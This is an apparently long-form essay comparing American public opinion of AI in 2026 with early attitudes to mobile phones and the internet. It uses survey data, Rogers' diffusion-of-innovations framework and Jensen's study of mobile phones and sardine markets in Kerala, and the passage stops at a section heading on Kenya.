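The mobile phone started out as expensive business equipment. Motorola's handset cost $3,500 in 1983, according to the Pew Research Center. Early owners seem to have been very happy with their phones. The Southeast Missourian, a local newspaper, reported a 1991 Gallup poll of cellular phone owners in which 56% believed their phones had helped raise company sales, 74% believed the phone made their life less stressful, and 54% believed it had improved their relationship with their spouse. The newspaper also described a study in which sales representatives with cellular phones made five more customer calls a week and earned up to $10,000 more a year, though that figure is a maximum and doesn't show the typical gain.

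These ratings are better than those online users gave the internet in 1995. But the owners had decided that a mobile phone was worth a lot of money before the poll, and people rarely tell an interviewer that they wasted their money. The poll also left out everyone who had decided not to buy a phone because of the price.

As mobile phones spread, people's reasons for using them changed. RCR Wireless News' *Cellular Users Pick Up Handset More Often for Personal Calling*, a trade-press report from when the United States had just over 25 million subscribers, describes a survey by the carrier Cellular One. The survey found that 70% of users said they used their phones mainly for personal reasons, and that 91% of users, and 97% of women, felt safer having a phone.

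Safety was the main attraction of mobile phones for many years. When the research firm IDC/Link asked subscribers what they primarily used their phones for, 54% said safety and security. RCR Wireless News' *Smaller Proportion of New Wireless Phone Users Are Buying for Safety* reported that a year later the figure was below half, with 27% saying business and 27% convenience. Yet these subscribers reported making only about two emergency calls a year. A phone in the glove compartment was a kind of insurance. Anyone who had imagined breaking down on an empty road at night could see its value without a demonstration, even if they hardly ever used it.

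RCR Wireless News' *Hong Kong Cellular Consumers Dial the Most, U.S. Users Least* reports on a Gallup survey of mobile phone owners in five countries, conducted for Motorola. Only about 44% of owners in the United States used their phones every day, compared with more than 93% in Hong Kong. American owners paid for their phones every month, and most still considered them good value, as did most owners in the other four countries.

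Everyday calls became common later, in large part because they got cheaper. Julie Rietman, who co-wrote the IDC/Link report, said that falling prices were leading people to use their phones for convenience. In a survey described in RCR Wireless News' *Straight from the Source*, safety was still the most common reason for using a cellular phone but had dropped to 42%. According to Verizon's *Unwired Americans 'Tell All' About How They're Using Mobile Phones*, the main reason people gave for buying a newer digital phone was to "make their lives easier", while users of older cellular phones still named safety. All of this evidence comes from the industry, which had an interest in finding that its customers were happy and called often. It had less reason to exaggerate the importance of emergencies over everyday calls, since customers who talk more have larger bills, so the early importance of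 safety is probably real.

Many Americans once said they would never buy a mobile phone. When about half of Americans owned one, Gallup asked the rest whether they expected to get one. Of these non-owners, 29% said they would within five years, 22% said they would later, and 47%, or about a quarter of all Americans, said they never would. This doesn't show that they thought mobile phones were useless, because cost, dislike of being reachable or satisfaction with their home phone could also have led them to that answer. Nearly all American adults now have a mobile phone, so most of those who said never and are still alive must now have one.

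Even owners were slow to regard the cell phone as essential. For the 2003 Lemelson-MIT Invention Index, a yearly survey of attitudes to inventions, pollsters asked which of five inventions people could not live without. According to MIT News' *A healthy sign*, 42% of adults chose the toothbrush, 37% the car, and 6% the cell phone, the same share as the personal computer and the microwave oven. The low score doesn't mean people found cell phones useless, since they could pick only one invention and most had a landline but no substitute for a toothbrush. It is still surprising for a technology whose usefulness was supposedly obvious when it appeared twenty years earlier.

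The next edition asked 1,023 adults which invention they most hated but could not live without. The cell phone came first with 30%, ahead of the alarm clock (25%) and television (23%), according to MIT News. Respondents were asked which invention they hated most, not whether they hated any, so the result does not mean that 30% of Americans hated cell phones. But it is an early sign that people could depend on cell phones without liking them. Stefan Marti, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, thought that people felt tethered to their own phones or were annoyed by other people's in restaurants and theaters. *Cell Phones to the Rescue* (Heimlich, 2006) reported that 52% of users kept their phones on all the time by March 2006, so nearly half still switched them off at least sometimes, more than two decades after the Chicago launch.

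### Opinion cooled as use grew

Americans have become less positive since 2000 on the broadest question, whether communications technology has made the world a better place, a worse place, or neither. A research project now based at the University of Southern California first asked this in 2000, when 65% said better, 8% worse and 27% neither. Cole's *Does the Internet make the world a better place?* reports that the share saying "better" fell to 56% in 2009, 51% in 2013 and 41% in 2023. If people had been slow to see the value of these technologies, one might expect their opinion to have improved over the years.

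The question first named the internet, pagers and cell phones. By 2008 the researchers had dropped pagers and added social media and tablets, so later respondents were judging a somewhat different list that included Facebook. That could explain part of the decline. It is less likely to explain the 15-point drop after 2009, when social media was already on the list, unless people's idea of social media had worsened.

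Jeffrey Cole, who runs the project, thinks it had. He attributes the fall first to lost privacy, scams and bullying, then to the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, and after 2016 to misinformation and political hostility. These are his interpretations, since respondents weren't asked for their reasons. He also notes that opinion stayed low during the pandemic, when people stuck at home depended on the internet more than ever.

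None of the problems on Cole's list is that the technology doesn't work. Someone who uses a phone for banking, shopping and keeping in touch with family may still tell a pollster that phones have made the world worse. Between 2000 and 2023, these technologies became much more useful to nearly everyone, while public opinion of their effect on the world fell. People who now remember the early internet as a time when everybody could see how good it was may be right about the mood. The polls show that the public thought well of the internet in 1999 and 2000, though not that people needed it.

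### What was plain early, and what was not

In 1995 only 8% of American adults had heard of the World Wide Web, and 3% had used it. Some 18 million homes had a computer with a modem, which connected it to the telephone line, but in more than 8 million of them nobody used the modem. Those households had already paid for the equipment, the most expensive part. In most cases they would still have had to pay for a subscription, but 46% of subscribers were paying less than $15 a month, so price can't be the whole explanation. Hindsight makes outcomes look more predictable than they were, and someone who says today that the internet was obviously useful is probably picturing maps, video and online shops rather than the internet of 1995.

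The value of e-mail and of being able to call for help from anywhere does seem to have been clear almost immediately. People used e-mail regularly while they were still trying out everything else, and many credited it with bringing them closer to their families. Both uses let people reach someone they already wanted to reach, and nobody had to explain why that was useful. People who say the older technologies proved themselves at once are right about these uses, but wrong about most of what makes a phone or an internet connection hard to give up now. Most of that either did not exist yet or was something hardly anyone did.

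Most internet users in 1995, and again in 1998, would not have missed the internet a lot. This weakens the common argument that if AI were important, it would have won ordinary people over by now. But it doesn't show that people will come round to AI as they did to the internet, because poll answers at the time did not reliably predict which technologies would last. In 1995 the Times Mirror Center found that 40% of people with a CD-ROM drive would miss it a lot, compared with 32% of people who went online, and concluded that consumers had taken to CD-ROMs more readily. Cole and his colleagues named the pager alongside the internet and the cell phone, but it had almost disappeared within a decade.

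## What people say about AI now, and why use has not brought approval

For *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), the polling firm YouGov asked 2,177 adult US citizens about AI and five other technologies between February 18 and March 1, 2026. Respondents said whether each technology's effects on society, and on their own life, had been positive, negative or neither. Because YouGov asked about all six in one survey with the same wording, the results allow a cleaner comparison than polls from different decades.

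| Technology | Own life: positive | Own life: neither | Own life: negative | Society: positive | Society: neither | Society: negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers | 72% | 21% | 5% | 77% | 15% | 5% |
| The internet | 72% | 18% | 8% | 65% | 16% | 16% |
| Smartphones | 66% | 19% | 13% | 61% | 15% | 21% |
| Television | 55% | 33% | 9% | 56% | 25% | 15% |
| Social media | 35% | 32% | 30% | 26% | 19% | 53% |
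| AI | 30% | 35% | 26% | 29% | 21% | 43% |

The remaining respondents were not sure. Where YouGov published no total, the figure is the sum of two rounded percentages and may be off by a percentage point.

AI ranks last for its effects on people's own lives and second to last for its effects on society. The largest group, 35%, said AI's effects on their own lives had been neither positive nor negative. Some probably meant that AI had not affected them, and others that the good and bad balanced out. Another 9% were not sure. Lambert's remark that AI has brought most people no tangible new goods fits both groups' answers well enough.

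A large neutral group is not unusual, though, even for a popular technology. Almost as many people, 33%, were neutral about television. The main difference is that 26% think AI has made their life worse, compared with 9% for television. Among those who gave a definite answer, 54% were positive about AI, 86% about television and 90% about the internet.

Like Bick and colleagues, YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. If its members are unusually comfortable with technology, the results for all six technologies would be too favorable, but their order would not obviously change.

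### The internet and AI at the same age

Everything else on YouGov's list has been around longer than generative AI, so it is fairer to compare AI with the internet at a similar age. In the Pew Research Center's 1999 poll, four years after the internet's commercial start, 69% of respondents called the internet a change for the better, 18% called it a change for the worse, and 7% said it hadn't made much difference. Generative AI was three and a quarter years old when YouGov ran its poll, and 29% of respondents called AI's effects on society positive while 43% called them negative.

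The questions differ in several ways. Pew asked about "a change for the better" without saying for whom, so people may have been thinking of society, themselves or both. Its middle answer suited only people who saw little effect, while YouGov's "neither positive nor negative" also suits people who see large effects in both directions. Pew interviewed people by telephone, and people tend to be a little more agreeable with a live interviewer than on a web page. The other items on the lists may also have affected the ratings. Pew's list included telemarketing and the cloning of sheep, which could have made the internet look good, whereas YouGov's respondents rated AI alongside computers and smartphones.

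These differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points. Among people who gave a positive or negative answer, 79% were positive about the internet in 1999 and 40% about AI in 2026. A poll of 2,545 adults in October 2026, when generative AI was just under four years old, offered no middle answer and got almost the same result. In it, 42% said AI was good for society and 57% said it was bad (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

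Maturity also doesn't explain the gap in how people rate the technologies' effects on society. The internet's rating is 65%, about the same as in 1999. It would have risen substantially if people came to approve of a technology as they got used to it. The public approved of the internet from early on, so it isn't an example of an unpopular technology that became popular.

The internet's greater maturity explains much more of the gap in how people rate the two technologies' effects on their own lives. In February 2000, 72% of internet users told Gallup that it had made their lives better, but only 54% of adults were online, so the users who said this were about 39% of all adults. Today 72% of all adults report positive effects from the internet, 42 points more than for AI. The internet's own rise since 2000 accounts for about 33 of those points. The other nine are a modest difference, given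 that AI was a year and a half younger when YouGov asked about it than the internet was in 2000.

Adults report negative effects from AI far more often than they did from the internet in its early years. In 2000, only 2% of internet users, or about 1% of all adults, said the internet had made their lives worse, while 26% of adults now report negative effects from AI.

Even if everyone who reported a positive effect from AI was among the 49% of adults who use chatbots, they would make up only about 61% of users, compared with 72% for the internet. However, chatbots are free to try, so they will attract more people who are only mildly interested.

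### Helpful to the user, bad for the country

Pew's February 2026 survey shows that the public can find AI useful and still expect it to do harm. Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 adults whether they used chatbots and, if so, whether chatbots helped or hurt them in five ways. Pew reported the answers as shares of all adults, so the last column of the table converts them to shares of the 49% who use chatbots.

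| Effect of chatbots on | Helps | Hurts | Neither | Helps, as a share of users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity | 30% | 5% | 14% | 61% |
| How informed they are | 28% | 5% | 16% | 57% |
| Creativity | 21% | 11% | 17% | 43% |
| Happiness | 8% | 5% | 36% | 16% |
| Relationships | 6% | 7% | 35% | 12% |

Most chatbot users therefore believe the tool helps them get things done, which is roughly what Davis meant by useful, but few think it makes them happier. E-mail may have given the early internet an advantage in making people happier. Only 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support, while 42% use them to search for information.

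Pew found that 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive impact on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected a negative impact, and 31% expected equal amounts of both. People were a little more hopeful about AI's impact on them personally, with 23% expecting it to be positive and 31% negative.

Since 30% of adults say chatbots help their productivity and only 16% expect AI to have a positive impact on society, at least 14% of adults must think AI helps them without expecting it to be good for society. That is nearly half of those who report the help. The real share is probably higher, because the minimum assumes that everyone who expects a positive impact also says chatbots help their productivity. Someone might hold both views because a chatbot drafts their letters today but they expect later AI to take their job in 2040.

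The gap between use and approval is clearest among young adults. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% to 28%). Yet 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49 and 37% of those 50 and over. Adults under 30 are also the most likely to expect it to be bad for them personally, at 37%. In 1999, by contrast, Pew Research Center found the least enthusiasm for the internet among people over 65.

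By contrast, 41% of YouGov's respondents under 30 said AI had affected their own life positively and 26% said negatively, the best balance of any age group. YouGov asked about effects so far, while Pew asked about the next two decades. Both results could be right if young people have gained the most from AI and also have the most to fear from it.

That can't be the whole explanation, because YouGov's under-30s were also no more negative than older people about AI's effects on society so far. In the October poll, which also asked about the present, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. YouGov's use of an opt-in panel may explain the difference. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves opt-in polls out of its comparison of surveys because they can be badly wrong. One opt-in poll it mentions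 had a fifth of adults under 30 agreeing that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew got only 3% when it put the question to a randomly recruited panel. YouGov's age breakdowns therefore deserve less trust than its overall comparison of technologies.

### Opinion barely moved during 2026

The best-known bad result for AI came from an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% had a negative one. Ranked by positive minus negative views, AI came third from the bottom of NBC's list of people, countries and institutions, just below the immigration enforcement agency ICE. More voters had a negative view of ICE (56%) than of AI, but AI ranked lower because so few had a positive view of it. More than a quarter had neither a positive nor a negative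 view of AI.

Roser compared five surveys that recruited respondents at random. In every one, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. The size of the gap depended on whether people could choose a middle answer. In the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered one, only 9% chose the positive answer.

Later polls show little sign of a change in overall opinion. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% said it would do more good. In September the figures were 53% and 34% (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Pew found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in a late September poll by the research group AP-NORC.

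Pew's longer series shows more about the effect of use. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2023, and was 9% in June 2026.

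Opinion thus became more negative around the time ChatGPT became famous, when few people had tried it. The share of adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% by 2026, but the balance of concern and excitement hardly changed. On average, using AI seems to have made people neither more nor less favorable toward it. Some users may have come to like AI more while news about it alarmed others, since the totals would not show opposing changes that cancelled out.

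Opinion did change in some groups. *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* (Cross, 2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in June, the first majority in that age group. Democrats and Republicans have also grown further apart. In September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

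### Worries that use does not settle

Commentators have offered many reasons for AI's unpopularity, but the polls mostly measure how common a worry is, not whether it makes people disapprove of AI. Almost everyone could share a worry that hardly affects their overall opinion.

Checking whether frequent users share a worry tells us a little more. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026, and mostly the same people again in June and July. It asked whether AI's effects over the next ten years would be positive or negative, for the country as a whole and in various areas of life. The table uses figures from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to show how many people expected negative effects. Frequent users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and occasional users had used it less.

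| Expect a negative effect on | Non-users | Occasional users | Frequent users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Household utility costs (February–March) | 34% | 39% | 38% |

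Frequent users are much less gloomy about AI's overall effect and about education, but just as likely as non-users to expect harm to jobs and privacy. (Non-users are more often unsure. Leaving out everyone who was unsure, non-users are about seven points more negative than frequent users on jobs, and 33 points more negative on the country overall.)

People who like AI are more likely to use it, so the table doesn't prove that use improves anyone's opinion. It does suggest why wider use has not brought approval. A student who asks a chatbot to explain algebra every evening can find out whether it explains algebra well, but not what AI will do to employment or what the company does with her questions. Even among frequent users, only 29% expected AI to be good for the country, the same share as expected it to be bad.

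Polls show that many people fear AI will hurt jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of adults expected AI to harm employment and 12% expected it to help. In the October poll reported by ABC News, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Groups that are more pessimistic about jobs also tend to be more pessimistic about AI generally. Among people under 30, 69% expected harm to employment and 47% expected AI to be bad for the country. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 50% and 30%.

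Fewer people expect to lose out themselves. In Annenberg's first survey, 29% of adults, or about 41% of those with work, were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. The figure was about 48% for workers aged 30 to 49 but only 33% for those under 30. This doesn't fit well with the idea that young people dislike AI because it threatens their own jobs, though the question was about losing a job, and young people may be more afraid of never being hired. Cross reports that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024.

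Worry about privacy is even more common. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to make it more secure. Of the 13 areas that Annenberg asked about, privacy had the worst balance of positive and negative answers. But people have worried about privacy for years and still liked their phones. In YouGov's survey, 83% were at least somewhat concerned about the effect of technology in general on personal privacy, while 62% said that technology had been good for their own life. Privacy is therefore a poor explanation for why AI is less popular than smartphones, unless people think AI is much worse for privacy.

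Electricity is a newer complaint. Angelo writes that AI's demand for power has pushed up Americans' utility bills, but gives no figures. In Annenberg's survey, concern was fairly weak for an issue said to drive opinion: 38% expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs, 14% expected a positive one, and 26% were not sure.

People feel more strongly about data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Opposition to new ones in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, and frequent AI users were nearly as opposed (60%) as non-users (64%). Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. If opposition to data centers were turning people against AI itself, both figures should have risen, so for now the two look like separate grievances.

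### Unrequested features and distrusted companies

Newport's title, *Who Asked For This?*, suggests another explanation, that people resent AI because companies keep putting it in front of them. Search engines place AI summaries above the results whether or not users want them, and some employers require staff to use AI. Most adults read the summaries, but Pew did not ask whether they were glad to have them, and reading a summary at the top of the page is weak evidence either way.

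Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. When Gottfried and colleagues asked about harm from using chatbots in their Pew survey, the most common answer was harm to creativity, from 11% of adults, and only 5% said chatbots hurt their productivity. Yet 26% of YouGov's respondents said that AI had affected their own life negatively. The two samples differ, and the total share reporting harm to Pew could exceed 11% because different people may have reported different harms. Still, the gap could also reflect worry about the future or harm from AI that people did not choose to use, such as an unhelpful customer service bot or a fake video that fooled a relative. Resentment of unrequested features is plausible, but the evidence for it comes more from commentary and anecdotes than from polling.

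Many Americans distrust the companies that develop AI. Quinnipiac found in September that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In Pew's survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Trust in technology companies in general is higher. In YouGov's survey, 47% trusted them at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, and 46% trusted them not much or not at all.

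Such distrust could explain why satisfied users still disapprove of AI, because someone can like a tool without wanting its owner to become more powerful. It also fits with the long fall in goodwill towards technology since 2000, which left the public more suspicious when AI arrived than when the internet did. But neither distrust nor fading goodwill has done that much damage to older products. Technology companies also make smartphones, and 61% of Americans still think those have been good for society.

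Some of the fears about AI are unlike anything pollsters recorded about the early internet. In September, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and in October 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. People with these fears would be unlikely to rate AI well just because it had helped them with an everyday task.

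People's views of AI also depend on the benefits they expect, just as they put up with the drawbacks of phones because they get so much from them. Expectations of AI's benefits are modest. Only 34% of Americans in the October poll thought there was a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, about the same share as saw a high risk of extinction. In 12 of Annenberg's 13 areas, more people expected harm than good. The exception was medical research and discoveries, where 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one. That benefit is large, but most people would get it through a doctor, and only if they got ill. The polls support Lambert and Newport to the extent that many people who are worried about AI don't expect it to do enough for them in daily life to make up for the risks.

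### Countries with more optimism

In much of the world people are more positive about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of data on AI, describes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Across those countries, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, but 52% agreed that such products made them nervous.

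Excitement about AI was highest in China and Indonesia, where less than half of people were nervous about it. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. People outside the West were also often more optimistic about practical benefits. Across all the countries, 56% thought AI would help them get things done faster, and in China 78% did. Only 33% of Americans expected AI to make their job better, compared with 40% overall.

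These comparisons need some care because Ipsos interviews people online, and in poorer countries those who answer online surveys are more likely than their compatriots to be educated and live in cities. Stanford HAI gives this warning about another online survey, by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, in which Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. More than 80% of employees surveyed in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, although data on whole populations show more AI use in richer countries. The University of Melbourne and KPMG report that differences between countries remain after they account for age and education, so the contrast is probably real, if exaggerated.

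The form of Ipsos' question may exaggerate the difference further. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement in AI's favor, and the tendency to agree with whatever a pollster proposes varies between cultures. The American polls mostly let people choose between a positive and a negative answer. Ipsos' 59% and Pew's 16% therefore don't show that the rest of the world is nearly four times as keen on AI.

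More recent evidence shows a similar pattern by income but is gloomier overall. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 37 countries, which found that concern about AI is especially widespread in high-income countries. As the title indicates, people outside the United States also fear that AI will cost jobs.

Trust in government may partly explain why opinions of AI differ between countries. In the United States, 31% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the AI Index's comparison. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this is only a correlation. But people in both can use many of the same chatbots, so usefulness alone probably doesn't explain the gap in their opinions.

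National attitudes also change over time. Between 2022 and 2025, as chatbots spread, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France, though both countries remained less positive than much of Asia. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in one year, while excitement rose by two.

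## How users come to notice a benefit

Far fewer people credit AI with improving their lives than credit smartphones or the internet. AI may do less for them, but many of its benefits may also be harder to notice.

The sociologist Everett Rogers studied why some innovations spread faster than others. Over five editions of a book on the subject, he developed a list of five attributes that affect the speed of adoption. All five concern how potential users perceive the innovation, so an advantage that nobody notices does not count. TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations* defines them roughly as follows:

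- Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than whatever it replaces.
- Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, past experience and needs.
- Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use. Unlike the other four, it slows adoption.
- Trialability is how far people can experiment with it on a small scale before committing themselves.
- Observability is how easily people can see its results. The Open University puts the emphasis on seeing the benefits that other people get.

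The table scores the three technologies as they were when new. The scores are judgements, and it is easy to be too generous to a technology known to have succeeded. Rogers counted price as part of relative advantage, but the first row excludes it to show how useful each technology was to the people who had it.

| Attribute | Mobile phone, 1980s and early 1990s | Internet, mid-1990s | Chatbot, since 2022 |
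| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative advantage | High: people could call from places with no telephone | Medium: e-mail was faster than the post, but most other uses were still unproven | Medium: a big help with some tasks, a slight one with a quick search |
| Compatibility | High: it used ordinary phone numbers and the existing habit of calling | Medium: it suited people who already worked at a computer | Medium: typing a question is familiar, but many people distrust AI |
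| Simplicity (low complexity) | High: the user dialled and talked | Low: the user had to set up a modem, software and a subscription | Medium: it is easy to start using and harder to use well |
| Trialability | Low: the handset was expensive and came with a monthly bill | Medium: a subscription ran by the month, and some people could try it at work or college | High: it is free to try on a device most people already own |
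| Observability | High: the caller got through at once, and bystanders saw and heard it | Medium: people went online indoors, but their e-mails reached others | Low: the result looks like any other text, and the user may have to check it |

The chatbot scores high only on trialability, yet it spread much faster in the United States than the mobile phone, which scores highest on everything else. A free trial speeds up adoption, but people's later opinion of the technology probably depends more on its advantages and on whether they can see them.

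People could easily see others using mobile phones. Katz and Sugiyama, in *Mobile Phones as Fashion Statements*, treat the phone partly as a decorative item to display. Televisions were also visible to others, and Kalba (2009) writes in *Adopting Mobile TV* that some early buyers put up an outdoor antenna before they owned a set. Chatbot users have nothing comparable to show. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Americans are using AI at work* (2026) mentions an art teacher, Joyce Hatzidakis, who uses a chatbot to "clean up" her messages to parents. The parents receive better messages but can't tell that a chatbot improved them.

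### New abilities and faster old tasks

Hatzidakis could already write to parents without a chatbot. An early mobile phone let a driver make a call from the side of an empty road, which had been impossible before. The sociologist Geser points out that the landline had freed people from having to be near each other but still tied them to particular places. On this view, mobile phones gave people a new ability, while chatbots mostly speed up searching and writing.

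The distinction is one of degree, because whether something counts as a new ability depends on how much trouble the old way was. Most drivers could already reach a payphone eventually, but Kalba describes the early mobile phone's advantage as not having to look for one, and perhaps queue for it, in equatorial heat or Nordic cold.

Suppose getting a task done is worth v to someone. The old way takes c₁ in money, time and trouble, and the new way takes a smaller amount, c₂. If v is greater than c₁, the person was already doing the task, and the new technology saves them c₁ − c₂. If v is between c₂ and c₁, they didn't do the task before, but now they do and gain v − c₂.

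For example, if a translator charges $40 for a letter and a chatbot translates it for almost nothing, a business that needs the translation saves about $40. Someone who would pay at most $15 to read a letter from a distant cousin would have left it unread, and now gains about $15. Reading the cousin's letter is the new ability, but the business gains more. When two people face the same costs, the one who used to pay always gains more than the one who went without, because the task was worth less than the old price to the person who went without.

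New abilities are therefore not always the larger benefits, but they are usually easier to notice than saved time. The person with the letter can point to it. The teacher who saves ten minutes on an e-mail soon uses them for something else, and may not remember the saving by the end of the term. Being able to call for help from the roadside was both a large benefit and a noticeable one, because a stranded driver badly needs help and, without a phone, might have had to walk a long way in the dark to get it.

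People seem to use AI mostly for old tasks. Edwards (2025), in *So far, only one-third of Americans have ever used AI for work*, reports a July 2025 poll in which 60% of American adults had used AI to search for information and 37% had used it for work tasks. Search can also be the task that AI improves least. In an interview carried by MarketBeat, Sanaa Wilson, a freelance data scientist, said she trusts Google's AI summaries for questions such as what day Christmas falls on but usually skips them. She uses AI heavily for coding, though, and said it had saved her hundreds of dollars in training. If she had asked a chatbot only the kinds of questions she asks Google, she might have concluded that AI was not very useful.

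Several other uses are harder to describe as a faster version of something people already did:

- **Tutoring.** A family that was paying a tutor saves money by using a chatbot. A family that could never afford one gets help with algebra at nine in the evening that it did not have before. Textbooks and free videos already existed, but they do not respond to a particular child's mistake.
- **Translation.** Free translation software is older than chatbots, so for a menu or a road sign the gain is small. It is larger for someone who needs to understand a long letter from a landlord and ask questions about it.
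- **Medical questions.** People could already search for their symptoms or call a doctor. A chatbot adds an answer that takes account of the details they give, at any hour. But they may be unable to tell whether the answer is right, so they can feel helped without having been helped.
- **Programs by people who cannot program.** Here the old way was to learn to code, hire someone or do without, and most people did without. A shopkeeper who describes a stock-tracking program and gets one that works has a new ability by any reasonable standard.

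These examples show that chatbots do more than speed up old tasks. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that most people use chatbots mainly to speed up old tasks, because few people have ever wished they could write a program, whereas almost everyone can imagine being stranded.

First uses are also a poor guide to later ones. Kalba recalls that when video recorders appeared in the late 1970s, people expected specialist programs to flourish, but ordinary feature films dominated rentals for nearly a decade. Searching and tidying up e-mails may likewise dominate the early use of AI and later give way to other uses, or they may be most of what the public will ever want from it.

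### Sardine prices in Kerala

Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, measured how mobile phones affected people who caught, sold and ate sardines in Kerala, a state in southern India. Before phones, a fisherman at sea did not know what fish was selling for at the markets along the coast. Fuel was expensive, the markets closed at about eight in the morning, and nobody could afford to store fish overnight. He could visit only one market a day, and he nearly always chose his local one.

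As a result, a lot of fish went to waste. On January 14, 1997, eleven fishermen arrived at Badagara beach, found no buyers left and dumped their catch in the sea. At two beaches within fifteen kilometers, sardines were selling for almost 10 rupees a kilogram, and 27 buyers were about to leave without any. Jensen calculated that a typical boat landing at Badagara was giving up as much as 3,400 rupees, or about $95, after fuel costs.

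Mobile phone coverage on this coast reached the area around Kozhikode in January 1997, Kannur in July 1998 and Kasaragod in May 2000. The signal carried 20 to 25 kilometers out to sea, where most of the boats fished. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing units every Tuesday from September 1996 to May 2001, so he could compare each area that gained coverage with areas that did not yet have it. The table shows the average gap between the highest and lowest prices among five beaches in each area, in rupees per kilogram.

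| Area | No coverage anywhere | Kozhikode covered | Kannur also covered | All three covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kozhikode | 7.60 | 1.86 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| Kannur | 8.19 | 7.30 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| Kasaragod | 8.24 | 7.27 | 7.60 | 2.56 |

When Kozhikode got coverage, its price gap fell by 5.74 rupees, while the gap in Kannur, which still had no phones, fell by 0.89. Subtracting the second change from the first removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole coast equally, such as a change in state fishing policy, and leaves 4.85 rupees as the estimated effect of phones. Jensen's estimate for all three areas together, which also accounts for weather and fuel prices, is about 5 rupees. The result is persuasive because the gap fell in each of the three areas when phones arrived there, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

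Fishermen with phones called buyers in several markets while still at sea, agreed on a price and then decided where to land. Everyone in the survey sold locally before phones arrived, but afterward 30% to 40% sold somewhere else on an average day. The share of fishermen who were unable to sell their catch on a typical day fell from between 5% and 8% to zero. Average profits rose by 133 rupees a day, or about 9%, and the price of sardines in the shops fell by nearly 4%.

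The fishermen who made the calls could easily see the benefit. When one buyer offered a low price and another a higher one, the fisherman sailed to the second and got the money that morning. He knew what he would have earned at home, whereas people who use a new technology rarely know how they would have done without it. A handset cost about 5,000 rupees, and the extra profit covered it in less than two months. At least 60% of the boats in each area eventually had a phone, at a time when less than 5% of the general population had one.

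People who made no calls also gained. Boats without phones earned an extra 97 rupees a day, compared with 184 for boats with phones. They gained because the boats with phones went elsewhere on days with a big local catch, leaving more buyers behind. Their owners might have noticed that they no longer had to throw fish away, but would not necessarily have known why. Shoppers had even less to notice, since Jensen valued their gain at 0.14 rupees per person per day, or roughly 4 rupees a month out of an average monthly budget of 678.

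Srinivasan and Burrell (2015), in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, returned to the same coast in 2012 and conducted 80 formal interviews across Kerala's fishing industry. They accepted Jensen's main finding but thought it depended on local conditions. Owners of the largest boats, with crews of 45 to 50, cared most about prices elsewhere and had investors in several ports who could auction their fish. Crews of four or five usually sold at home because their catch was too small to justify a detour and they wanted to rest. Srinivasan and Burrell also found that some buyers colluded and some lenders restricted where boats could sell, though the fishermen Jensen interviewed had reported neither problem.

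Few of the people interviewed judged phones by their effect on income alone. They used phones to tell an auctioneer when they would land, share good fishing spots and get help in an emergency. One fisher said that a satellite phone had saved the crew's lives after their boat ran out of fuel. Early American mobile phone owners also put safety first.

### Sending money home in Kenya

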